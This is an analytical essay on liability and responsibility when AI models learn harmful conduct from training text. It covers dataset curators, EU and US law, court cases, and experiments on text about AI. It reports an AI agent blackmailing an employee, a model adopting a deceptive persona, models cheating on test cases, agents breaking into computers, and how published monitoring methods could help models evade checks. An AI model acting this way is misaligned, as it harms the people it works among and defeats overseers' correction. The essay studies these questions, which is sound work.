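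LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that it had tried to remove such links but there was "no guarantee all of them are out". This shows that LAION knew of the general risk, but not that it knew of any particular link. In August 2022, a complaint flagged one suspicious entry on Hugging Face. According to 404 Media, an engineer on the dataset replied seven months later that the link was dead, and removed the entry because of its caption.

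LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, 2023, and urged users to delete or clean their copies. It complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, only a day before publication. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version. It had checked its entries against more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection groups, along with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead (LAION, 2024). Comparing the two versions could have helped someone find illegal images, but LAION removed about 65 million other entries at the same time, which hid those links.

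Those 65 million entries also suggest that researchers would have lost little data if LAION had taken more care. Almost all the matches had scored above 0.99 on LAION's own scale of how likely an image was to be unsafe. For the cleaned version, LAION dropped entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious captions, about 1% of the dataset. It could have done this before the original release, though it might still have missed some illegal links.

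Thiel's report also recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, later removed the model from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Stability AI, which had funded the dataset, replied that its own models used a filtered part of it. Google's developers had audited an earlier LAION dataset and found pornography and racist slurs, and Google said it never released the one model it had trained on that dataset. Developers can evidently inspect the datasets they receive, so a curator's failure would not excuse a developer that trained on the data without checking it.

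### Components under the EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, and the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) reads software as including any AI. If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's maker, and the victim can claim the whole loss from either. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the example of an automated car that hits someone because of the AI model inside it, where the model's developer could be liable together with the car manufacturer. A dataset supplier would be one step further up the supply chain, as the maker of a component of the model.

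Whether a dataset can be a component is unsettled. The directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible, raw material or related service", integrated into or connected to a product. Montinaro (2024), in *Responsible data sharing for AI*, thought the 2022 draft seemed broad enough to cover data supplied for AI, but called this a matter of interpretation. The final definition added raw materials, which strengthens the case for including datasets.

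The directive's preamble supports the opposite view, since it states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, suggests limiting this exclusion to pure information, such as wrong medical advice in a newspaper. A supplier could answer that a corpus consists largely of articles and books, and a claimant could reply that the developer used them to build software, not to inform anybody. The directive also treats some services as components even though services are not products, which suggests that a component need not itself be a product. Still, a court might not consider training text to be integrated into a model, because apart from passages the model memorises, the text leaves only adjustments to the weights.

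Dataset suppliers would have defences even if datasets counted as components. A component maker is not liable if the defect is due to the product's design or to the product maker's instructions. Like the American rule, these defences would help a vendor that wrote what the developer ordered. Wagner, who thinks whoever controls a risk should be liable for it, also reads the directive as protecting suppliers whose work someone else integrates without their consent.

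Most free datasets would fall outside the directive. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and if a company builds such software into a product, the company is liable for its defects instead of the volunteers. The exemption may not cover a collection of text, which is not obviously software, but this probably matters little because, as Wagner points out, the directive applies only to commercial suppliers. A company that gives away a dataset to promote its paid services might still count as one. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for adopting the directive into national law, and the old rules will still apply to products already on the market by then.

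### Finding the supplier

A victim cannot sue a supplier without knowing who it was. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, requires developers to name the large public datasets they used. For text they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10% of web domains by content taken, though small companies can list fewer. A general description is usually enough for private data.

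The employee could learn from such a summary that the developer had used a certain public dataset, and could then have experts search it for the ship story. The summary would help less with a paid vendor because the vendor's name may not appear, even though vendors are the suppliers a victim has the best chance of suing. It also would not show which texts affected the agent. The product liability directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible, which would probably reveal more.

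The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act also requires contracts between providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers of components and services. These contracts may settle which company pays, but a victim has no general right to see them. According to Montinaro, an amended draft of the Act from June 2023 had expressly included data suppliers among those who must cooperate with such providers.

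### Keeping datasets open

Liability could end open datasets, because a non-profit that gives data away has no revenue to cover lawsuits. LAION argues that it cannot clean the whole public web with limited resources, and that open data lets anyone inspect a dataset and repeat an experiment. The Stanford findings support the point about inspection, because Thiel could search LAION-5B once LAION had published it, whereas outsiders cannot search most commercial developers' data. If lawsuits led curators to keep datasets private, similar material might stay in use without anyone finding it.

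Most of this damage would be avoided if the duty applied only to a curator that knew of a specific danger or had promised to screen for it. LAION would have had to deal promptly with the complaint of August 2022, but would not have had to examine billions of links. An archive holding the ship story would owe the employee nothing, even if a developer had announced that its agent learned blackmail from fiction, because the archive could not tell from the announcement which stories to remove.

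But such a rule rewards curators for promising nothing and not checking their data. Marcus Rogers, who works on cybersecurity at Purdue University, told 404 Media that "Companies just don't want to know." For illegal images, child protection groups keep lists of known material, and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking future datasets against them. LAION came to the same conclusion after finding that filters alone were not reliable enough. A court could reasonably expect anyone publishing a large image dataset to run that check, even if nobody had complained. No comparable list exists of texts that teach models to blackmail people, and nobody could compile one without first finding out which texts have that effect.

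## The view that writers should take care even where the law does not require it

A writer with no legal duty to be careful can still have good reason to be. This view concerns what a considerate person would do before publishing, when being careful may take only a few minutes. The ship story's author hardly faced that choice in 2011, when few people expected machines to learn how to behave from magazine fiction. Someone who publishes a similar story in 2026 probably knows that a crawler may collect it.

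Some people already write with models in mind. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* describes efforts to win chatbots' attention by writing more like them, and even by being nice to them. A writer who hopes to influence models this way can hardly claim that writing has no influence on them.

Stories about hostile machines might do harm together even if no single story makes a detectable difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. Together they cause agony, and Parfit concluded that each of them acts wrongly because of what they do together. But stories are worth something to their readers, while the buttons only hurt people, so the argument supports precautions that take little effort much better than it supports giving up the subject.

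### What Turner and nostalgebraist ask for

TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, argued that a model trained to predict blog posts about powerful AI having bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. (Misalignment means that a model's aims or conduct differ from what its developer intended.)

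Turner addresses his requests to researchers and developers. He wants someone to build a dataset for measuring the problem in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale. If the results are good, he wants a large developer to apply the remedies. These include filtering the text out and giving more weight to optimistic writing about AI. Another is conditional pretraining, in which the developer labels stories as good or bad so that the model learns to tell them apart. A fourth, gradient routing, confines what a model learns from chosen texts to one part of its network.

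Turner does not ask writers to be quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI takeover scenario *AI 2027*, asked him to say so prominently. Turner first called the suggestion too defensive, then added a warning headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among the trillions of other tokens, or word fragments, in a corpus. But he wrote that if the effect is strong and most developers ignore it, public discussion "of course will have a cost", though he guessed that the risks of AI were still worth talking about.

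In the essay *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) was more concerned with how little developers had written. Nostalgebraist argued that they invented the assistant character with hardly any description, and that models filled in the rest partly from what people say about language models. In comments on the essay, nostalgebraist asked the people who train leading models to write the character in full and to be honest with it about what it is, and said everyone else could help by describing the AI they would like to see. Nostalgebraist thought people had been "incredibly specific, verbose, and imaginative" about the ways AI could harm them and had treated its virtues as an afterthought.

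Turner would leave writers alone and change what developers do with their work, while nostalgebraist also wants people to write something new. Neither saw a need for anyone to censor worries about AI, and neither would ask the ship story's author to withdraw it. A commenter on Turner's essay, posting as Darkness, went further and thought that people who discuss misaligned AI online have a responsibility to keep scrapers away from those discussions as far as they can. Darkness also urged website owners to learn how to do this.

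### Whether holding back would help

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubted in a comment on *the void* that it would help much if people stopped publishing material that casts humans and AI as adversaries. Such material includes discussions of AI risk and accounts of tests in which researchers lie to models.

Marks thought developers would probably reward bad conduct during training whatever the corpus contained. A model learning to program may get credit for code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. If nobody notices, the model learns to cheat, and stories about honest robots will not undo that. He would rather improve the checking, or perhaps tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that using it need not teach the model that it has a bad character. Users also send hostile text to deployed models. Some threaten to torture a model's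 mother to get an answer, and writers cannot prevent such messages by taking care over what they publish.

This is a good argument against relying on writers' restraint, though Marks granted that a more hopeful body of text might help a little. The argument applies better to cheating than to blackmail, because a developer could easily reward faulty code by accident but is much less likely to have rewarded threats to office workers.

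Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, offered a toy model in the same discussion. Suppose that a model can end up with either a good character or a bad one. Writing about misalignment shifts the odds towards the bad one by a couple of bits, where each bit doubles the odds, and post-training pushes much harder the other way. If text adds *t* bits and post-training removes *p* bits, then

final odds of the bad character = starting odds × 2^(*t* − *p*).

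If the starting odds are even, *t* = 2 and *p* = 20 (all invented figures), the odds of the bad character are about four in a million, compared with about one in a million without the extra text. The text quadruples the risk, but the risk is tiny either way.

Another participant in the discussion of *the void* pointed out that many characters would behave well throughout training, including some that would later behave badly. Post-training rewards them all equally, so *p* is zero between any two of them and the fourfold difference remains. This point deserves more weight than it has in Hubinger's model, because *Alignment Pretraining* reports that post-training weakened the effects of such text but did not eliminate them.

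### What silence would cost

Martin Randall, another commenter on Turner's essay, struggled to think of a case where the warnings were a mistake. He argued that the warnings did negligible harm if ordinary human text cannot produce a misaligned AI. If it can, developers need to know, and they can't find out unless people talk about it. Silence would have been right only if the danger came solely from text about misaligned AI, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already introduced that. The argument works well for general warnings but less well for repeating them for the thousandth time, because the amount of such text may matter even if some of it was always going to exist.

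Kokotajlo feared that people would use Turner's idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who worries about AI. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, has a stake in the question because it publishes frightening scenarios. Its paper *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls any one story a drop in the ocean, with less power to do harm than to make people think. The paper compares relying on writers' silence to getting into a self-driving car steered by the sum of human text, then begging everyone not to mention Death Valley. It argues that developers should instead clean their data if experiments later prove the worry right.

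One expert consulted by the AI Futures Project was more concerned about research that describes a particular model, because a later model might take the description to be about itself. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports a similar case, in which a version of Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from transcripts that Anthropic researchers had published. The model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company in the researchers' made-up scenario.

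Researchers who release test transcripts have a stronger reason to take care than novelists do, because the transcripts are about named models and researchers can usually keep those files separate from the findings that people need to read.

### Reactions to Anthropic's statement

In a May 2026 statement, Anthropic blamed internet text in general, but in its technical post it wrote that the model had most likely learned unsafe behaviour "through science fiction stories", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). IFLScience then told its readers that the culprit was "science fiction writers".

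The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) blamed a wider group, concluding that Claude threatened a fictional executive "because we wrote the script". It found this explanation plausible but was unsure whether it was complete. If "we" means everyone who ever wrote about AI, the explanation gives no particular person a duty to act and overlooks the company that chose the training text.

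Silicon Canals had also reported science fiction as the proven cause, but corrected its article on October 3, 2026. It now points instead to the gaps in safety training and says the research gives no factual basis for holding novelists responsible. This is a fairer reading of the research than the headlines gave.

No detailed answer from a novelist has come to light. Earlier, a science fiction writer had objected to the theory in a comment on Transformer's article. The commenter argued that machines in fiction resist being switched off because resistance makes sense for almost any machine with goals, so a sufficiently intelligent one would work this out without reading a novel. That may be true of a very capable planner, but it doesn't settle whether the models in Anthropic's tests were reasoning or imitating. Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

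### Marker strings, separate hosting and opt-outs

The simplest option for a writer who wants to publish a warning but keep it out of training data is to add a canary string, a long, unique sequence of characters, to the document. A data curator can search for the string and discard every file that contains it. If a model can later complete the string, that is strong evidence that its developer trained on marked text. Anthropic committed to marking its transcripts this way after the Jones Foods episode.

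Adding the string takes the author seconds, but it does nothing unless the curator or developer filters for it, and developers do not seem to do so reliably. Anyone who copies the document can also leave the string out. The worst outcome would be for an author to publish something risky only because the string made it feel safe.

Separate hosting depends less on developers' goodwill. A researcher can publish the findings on an ordinary page and put the transcripts in an archive behind a check that blocks simple bots. Volunteers have built a free tool that sets this up in under half an hour. The author and the host have to act, and everyone who downloads the archive has to be careful not to repost it. A determined scraper can still pay a tiny sum to get past the check.

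A website's operator, who is often not the author, can opt out by publishing a file that asks crawlers to stay away, but this works only if the crawlers' operators comply. *Scraping the Web?* reports that bots collecting training data often ignore such requests, and that the internet company Cloudflare now lets publishers lure them into a maze of AI-generated decoy pages. In the European Union, copyright holders can reserve their rights against commercial text mining, which gives the request some legal force.

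If only conscientious people opted out, the training corpus would lose careful research on how AI should behave but keep the pulp fiction. Exclusion makes most sense for technical accounts of how developers catch misbehaving models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that a model not trained on them would have to work out for itself how to evade security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that gave it away.

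Other people would rather add text. Aaron Silverbook received a $5,000 grant for roughly five thousand novels about AI going well, according to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*. The novels would affect a model only if crawlers found them and curators kept them, and a curator might reasonably discard thousands of similar books as spam.

### The comparison with suicide reporting

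Journalists have accepted voluntary limits of this kind before. The World Health Organization advises reporters not to sensationalise a suicide or describe the method, and to tell readers where to get help. It has also published advice for people who make films and plays.

Guidelines on reporting suicide rest on evidence of imitation. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. They found no clear increase after general reporting of suicide. Restraint also seems to work. Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck reported in 1998 that suicides and attempts in Vienna's underground fell by about 80% within months after the city's newspapers adopted guidelines in 1987. The numbers were small and came from one city,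 but the drop was sudden and lasted.

The suicide-reporting guidelines support a modest version of the view about AI. Under them, journalists can still cover suicide but should leave out details that add danger and little understanding. A safety researcher can likewise explain that a model blackmailed someone without posting thousands of complete transcripts on the open web. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had earlier linked stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis to lower suicide rates, which is some encouragement for nostalgebraist's hope that better stories might help.

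A novelist has much less guidance than a newspaper editor. Nobody has measured how a single published story about AI affects a commercial model, so no guideline could tell the novelist which details to leave out. The blackmail may also be the whole plot. Vienna had a few newspapers whose editors could agree on a policy, and readers soon stopped seeing an old report. By contrast, millions of people write about AI, and a crawler may collect a story from 2011 as readily as one from last week.

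The suicide guidelines also exist because newspapers reach vulnerable readers directly, whereas the ship story affects the freight company's employee through a developer's model.

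## Whether a model's output is a product or protected speech

The employee is unlikely to recover damages from the ship story's author or from an archive that copied the story. If courts treat the agent's messages like a book, the rules that protect authors and publishers may protect the developer too, and then nobody in the chain would owe the employee damages. If they treat the agent as a defective product, the developer might have to pay even though it took reasonable care.

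A plaintiff can claim strict liability only if the model is a product. Whether its output is protected speech matters more, because the First Amendment limits damages for protected speech under any theory, including negligence. A court could decide that a chatbot is a service and that its output is not protected speech, which would leave the plaintiff with an ordinary negligence claim. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, predicts that First Amendment protection would defeat most tort claims over chatbots unless the plaintiff could prove incitement.

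### The case for protection

The main argument for protecting a model's output is that the First Amendment protects people's freedom to receive speech as well as to speak. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, concedes that a model has no rights and no self to express. But courts have protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the audience's sake, and people can learn at least as much from a chatbot. If those premises hold, a state that punishes a company for what its chatbot writes is restricting what the public can read. Volokh gives the example of a law against AI output that criticises the government, which would be alarming whether or not a human wrote the criticism.

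Volokh also argues that developers steer a model's output by choosing its training data and adjusting the model afterwards, much as a publisher steers a newspaper. Users have their own claim as speakers because they write with a model's help.

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) compares developers to a Los Angeles bookseller whose conviction the Supreme Court overturned in 1959. A city ordinance had held booksellers responsible for obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The justices reasoned that such a seller would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold thinks pressure on developers would restrict the public's access to information in the same way. He also rejects the argument that a model is open to safety regulation because it is a product. He argues that books and films are products too, and a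 harmful message does not make them defective.

The bookseller's case counts against strict liability because the justices objected to punishing a seller who did not know what the book contained. It helps a developer less if the developer had already seen its own agent make threats in tests.

Law professor Jane Bambauer reaches a similar result through tort law. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech* summarises her argument that a duty of care depends on the relationship between the parties. Someone who asks a chatbot a general question is much like someone who reads a book or talks to a stranger, and courts rarely find a duty in either case. Bambauer therefore proposes that courts start by presuming that AI output carries the same duties as search results or mass media.

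The presumption could give way for a system built to give medical advice, which might owe its users what a doctor owes a patient. In a Jotwell review of Bambauer's essay, Margot Kaminski describes another of its analogies, which compares a developer to a parent who failed to supervise a precocious child. That analogy seems to fit the office agent better than the comparison to a search engine does. Bambauer does not think the existing rules are ideal, and in an introduction reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she concludes that they could turn out too broad, too narrow or both.

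### The case against protection

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argues that protected speech must be a communication from someone with First Amendment rights, which a model does not have. The developer does not communicate through the output, because it built the model to produce almost any output and cannot write or reliably predict the answers. A user who asks a question is not the author of the answer. A company has only the speech rights it derives from the people in it, so corporate ownership of the model adds no further rights. If this is right, nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model answers.

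The premise about developers looks weakest when a developer has carefully trained a chatbot to follow written principles, because the chatbot's answers may express those principles fairly closely. It looks strongest for the blackmail, which no developer wanted its agent to write.

Salib still gives AI output some protection, because people benefit from reading it and can use models as tools for their own speech. But he thinks courts should apply more lenient tests to laws that restrict it. He and Volokh both take readers' interests into account, but they disagree about how strong a reason the state needs to restrict the output.

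The argument about developers' choices could also work against developers. A company that calls its selection of training text an act of expression cannot easily claim that someone else is responsible for that text's influence.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One of the first judges to consider these arguments was hearing a suit over a teenager's death. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. According to the complaint, he became dependent on chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one. Some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family, and his parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and told the chatbot he could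 come home to it right away, and it encouraged him to. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had once employed the founders and later provided the company with computing power. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was a service rather than a product. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, continue.

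Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video game characters and people on social media without explaining what made its output expressive in the same way. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

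In her product claims, Garcia complained that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users block indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

That line is hard to draw. A chatbot writes "Uhm" because of a design choice, but the word is also part of what it says. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged defects, and a plaintiff could say something similar about almost any chatbot conversation. Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, thought the product ruling was correct because it avoided the content of the conversations. But she criticised the speech ruling and noted that Conway herself had called the chatbot's output "expressions".

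Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the company had released an app whose risks it allegedly knew about and could control. She allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component to proceed. But she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact. The blackmailed employee would face the same obstacle in Florida.

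The ruling has limited weight as precedent because Conway had to accept Garcia's allegations as true, she left the speech question open, and other courts do not have to follow her. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech organisation FIRE, urged her to let an appeals court consider the issue immediately, but the case ended without an appellate decision. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms.

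### Rulings since Garcia

Two days before Conway's decision, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a libel suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge applied ordinary libel law, including the constitutional rule that public figures must prove the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That rule makes most sense if the output has some constitutional protection. Walters lost for several reasons, including that the journalist had not believed the accusation.

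Other judges have taken up Barrett's question in social media cases. Barthold cites the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, on a California law about addictive feeds, and a North Carolina decision in a suit against TikTok. He objects that other judges have treated questions Barrett only raised as if she had answered them.

*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This is a standard test for whether a product is defective, but a court would first have to accept that ChatGPT is a product.

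A suit can also proceed before a court settles either question. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) covers a case in which a man killed his mother and then himself. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it, but only because related cases in state court would not resolve every claim. The speech defence has come up more directly in Florida, where a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

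Congress could settle whether a model's output is a product. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have introduced a bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems. But a statute cannot take away constitutional protection, so developers could still raise a First Amendment defense.

### A compass and a book about compasses

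American courts have treated one kind of published information, the aeronautical chart, as a product. In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people aboard. The crew was using a chart from the publisher Jeppesen that showed the approach from above and from the side. The two views appeared to have the same scale but did not. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product.

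Four years later the same court upheld Jeppesen's liability for a chart used in a fatal crash in Alaska. This time the chart accurately showed a landing procedure that the US government had designed, and Jeppesen argued that any mistake was the government's. The court answered that Jeppesen had turned the procedure into its own product and could have detected the error. A developer that blames its training text makes much the same argument, though it changes its source material far more than Jeppesen did.

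In the mushroom case, the Ninth Circuit compared such charts to a compass and the guide to a book on how to use one. The court also said that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

The difference seems to be how people use the information. A pilot in cloud follows the chart and cannot stop to consider whether it is right, while a reader can compare a mushroom guide with other books or decide that the risk is too great. On this reasoning, a chatbot that discusses mushrooms is like the guide, but an app that photographs a mushroom and displays a green light is much closer to the compass. The judges did not fully explain the distinction, and people's lives can depend on guidebooks too.

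### Agents that act

An agent that deletes files or transfers money is not giving anyone information. Tone, whose employer FIRE generally favours protection for AI output, accepts that liability for agents may not involve speech. He says existing tort law covers harm like that caused by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that when an AI agent gains access to a computer, a person does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, Techdirt reported. The ruling treats what an agent does as human conduct, though courts still have to work out which person is doing the accessing.

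Agents act by producing text, such as commands to other software, and a developer might argue that this text is protected speech. A 2000 decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, suggests that the argument would fail. The case concerned a program that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers had told customers to follow the signals without using their own judgement. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect signals used in this mechanical way, because they worked like commands to a machine. An agent's commands actually go to a machine, so the case for protecting them is even weaker.

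The blackmail email is harder to classify because a person read it. But the First Amendment has never protected blackmail. Volokh's argument about readers also hardly applies, because the freight company did not ask for the threat and the employee did not want to receive it.

A careless developer could still cite *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court case about online threats, because it requires proof of at least recklessness. Nina Brown, another law professor, proposes treating a chatbot's tendency to defame people as a design defect. Kaminski is unsure whether that approach would survive *Counterman*, though she thinks there may be room for it. Ayres and Balkin answer persuasively that a program does not censor itself out of fear. The public loses nothing if developers train office agents never to blackmail anyone, provided the agents can still send a firm demand for payment.

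Even without the constitutional defence, strict liability would remain uncertain. The mushroom case excludes ideas and expression from the definition of a product, and a court might say that the employee is complaining about the words of an email. The employee should instead describe the defect as the agent's readiness to use private information against people, which is a fair description of what went wrong. A book can persuade its reader to do something dangerous, but the employee was harmed because the agent had the evidence and could carry out its threat.

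### Section 230

Section 230 may also give developers a defence, but it protects online services only for information that somebody else provided. The developer in the example could use its announcement that the agent learned blackmail from fiction to argue that the ship story's author provided the information and the agent merely passed it on. If a court agreed, the employee could sue only the author, who would win under the cases about books and games. Tracing the harm to the story would then leave the employee unable to recover damages from either the developer or the author.

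This argument will probably fail. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, and Volokh argues that this includes a company whose model composes text. He explains that a blogger who reposts someone else's libel is immune, but one who composes a new libel is not, even if each word was copied from a different web page. The agent's email also contained new material, since it described the employee's own affair, which appears nowhere in a story from 2011.

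Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, add that a model can produce harmful text without having trained on any one harmful document. They also think that immunity under Section 230 depends heavily on how a system works. The developer of a search tool that only quotes web pages has a good claim to it, but the developer of a model that writes its own answers has a poor one. The latter's claim would be stronger if the model repeated a memorised passage word for word, provided the author had written the passage for the internet, which might exclude a scanned novel.

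Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said that it does not cover generative AI. The James Madison Institute (2025) argues instead that models remixing other people's speech would probably qualify for its protection. The institute also calls the choice of training data an expressive decision by the developer. The institute's two claims are hard to reconcile, because the more the output expresses the developer's choices, the less it looks like information from somebody else.

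The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on similar reasoning in 2024 in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. The judges held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. A New York appeals court took the opposite view in the Buffalo case. Both cases involved videos and posts that users had made, so a developer whose model wrote the harmful text has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than TikTok had.

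### European law

Europe's highest court has decided a case much like the one about the mushroom guide. On December 31, 2016, an Austrian newspaper printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column mistakenly gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a severe skin reaction and sued the publisher, Krone-Verlag.

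The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product under the 1985 directive then in force. The newspaper was a physical object, but the advice in it was a service, not one of the object's characteristics. The judges relied on the definition of a product, not on freedom of expression, and they left open suing for carelessness under national law.

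The new Product Liability Directive still excludes information, but it covers software, whether it runs in the cloud or on a customer's device, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. If a chatbot made the horseradish mistake, its developer would call the answer information, as in *Krone-Verlag*, and the injured user would call the software defective because it gave dangerous answers. The user seems to have the better argument, at least if the same fault affects many answers, but the court has not ruled on it. The office agent is an easier case because its job is to carry out tasks.

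The directive could also help the employee recover damages, where a claim under American negligence law would be weak. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health, and the financial losses that result. An employee with a diagnosed illness could claim for months of lost pay, but distress alone would not be enough. A victim who lost only money would have to rely on other law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

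The freight company's agent would fall under the old rules if it was already on sale by December 9, 2026. But according to the directive's preamble, a substantial modification through an update or continued learning counts as a new release, so a developer that substantially modifies an older agent in 2027 could bring it under the new rules.

Germany's cabinet approved a bill for a new product liability act in December 2025, but it is unclear how many of the 27 member states will meet the December 9 deadline for national laws. A delay would matter to victims because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. National courts would have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed, which in some countries might not be enough to make a developer pay.

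## Whether harmful conduct can be traced to text in the corpus

Anyone who blames a text for a model's conduct has to prove that the text made a difference. The developer in the freight company example made that claim when it announced that its agent had learned blackmail from fiction. Researchers can test such a claim better than anyone could test whether *Doom* led Michael Carneal to kill, because they can train another model on different text and compare the two. So far they have done this mostly for whole classes of text, in fairly small models, and they usually have only an estimate of a single story's effect.

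### Models trained with and without text about AI

Cameron Tice and colleagues published the most direct test, *Alignment Pretraining*, in early 2026. They compared models with 6.9 billion weights that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI, including hostile machines such as HAL 9000, the computer that kills crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the web text, which they replaced by repeating some of what remained. They trained two more models on ordinary text plus a supplement amounting to about 1% of the corpus. In one supplement AI systems misbehaved, and in the other they behaved well, often after considering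 misbehaving. Other AI models wrote nearly 15 million documents for the two supplements, including mock research papers, news reports, science fiction and film summaries.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Some questions came from articles about AI safety and others from textbooks. The supplements covered only the situations in the article questions, so the textbook questions tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

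The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows the results after the researchers gave all four models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Negative text added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
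| Positive text added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The first two rows support the developer's claim that text about AI can affect how a model behaves. But the extra negative text had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions, while the positive text had a very large effect on both. A shortage of good examples seems to have mattered more than the presence of bad ones.

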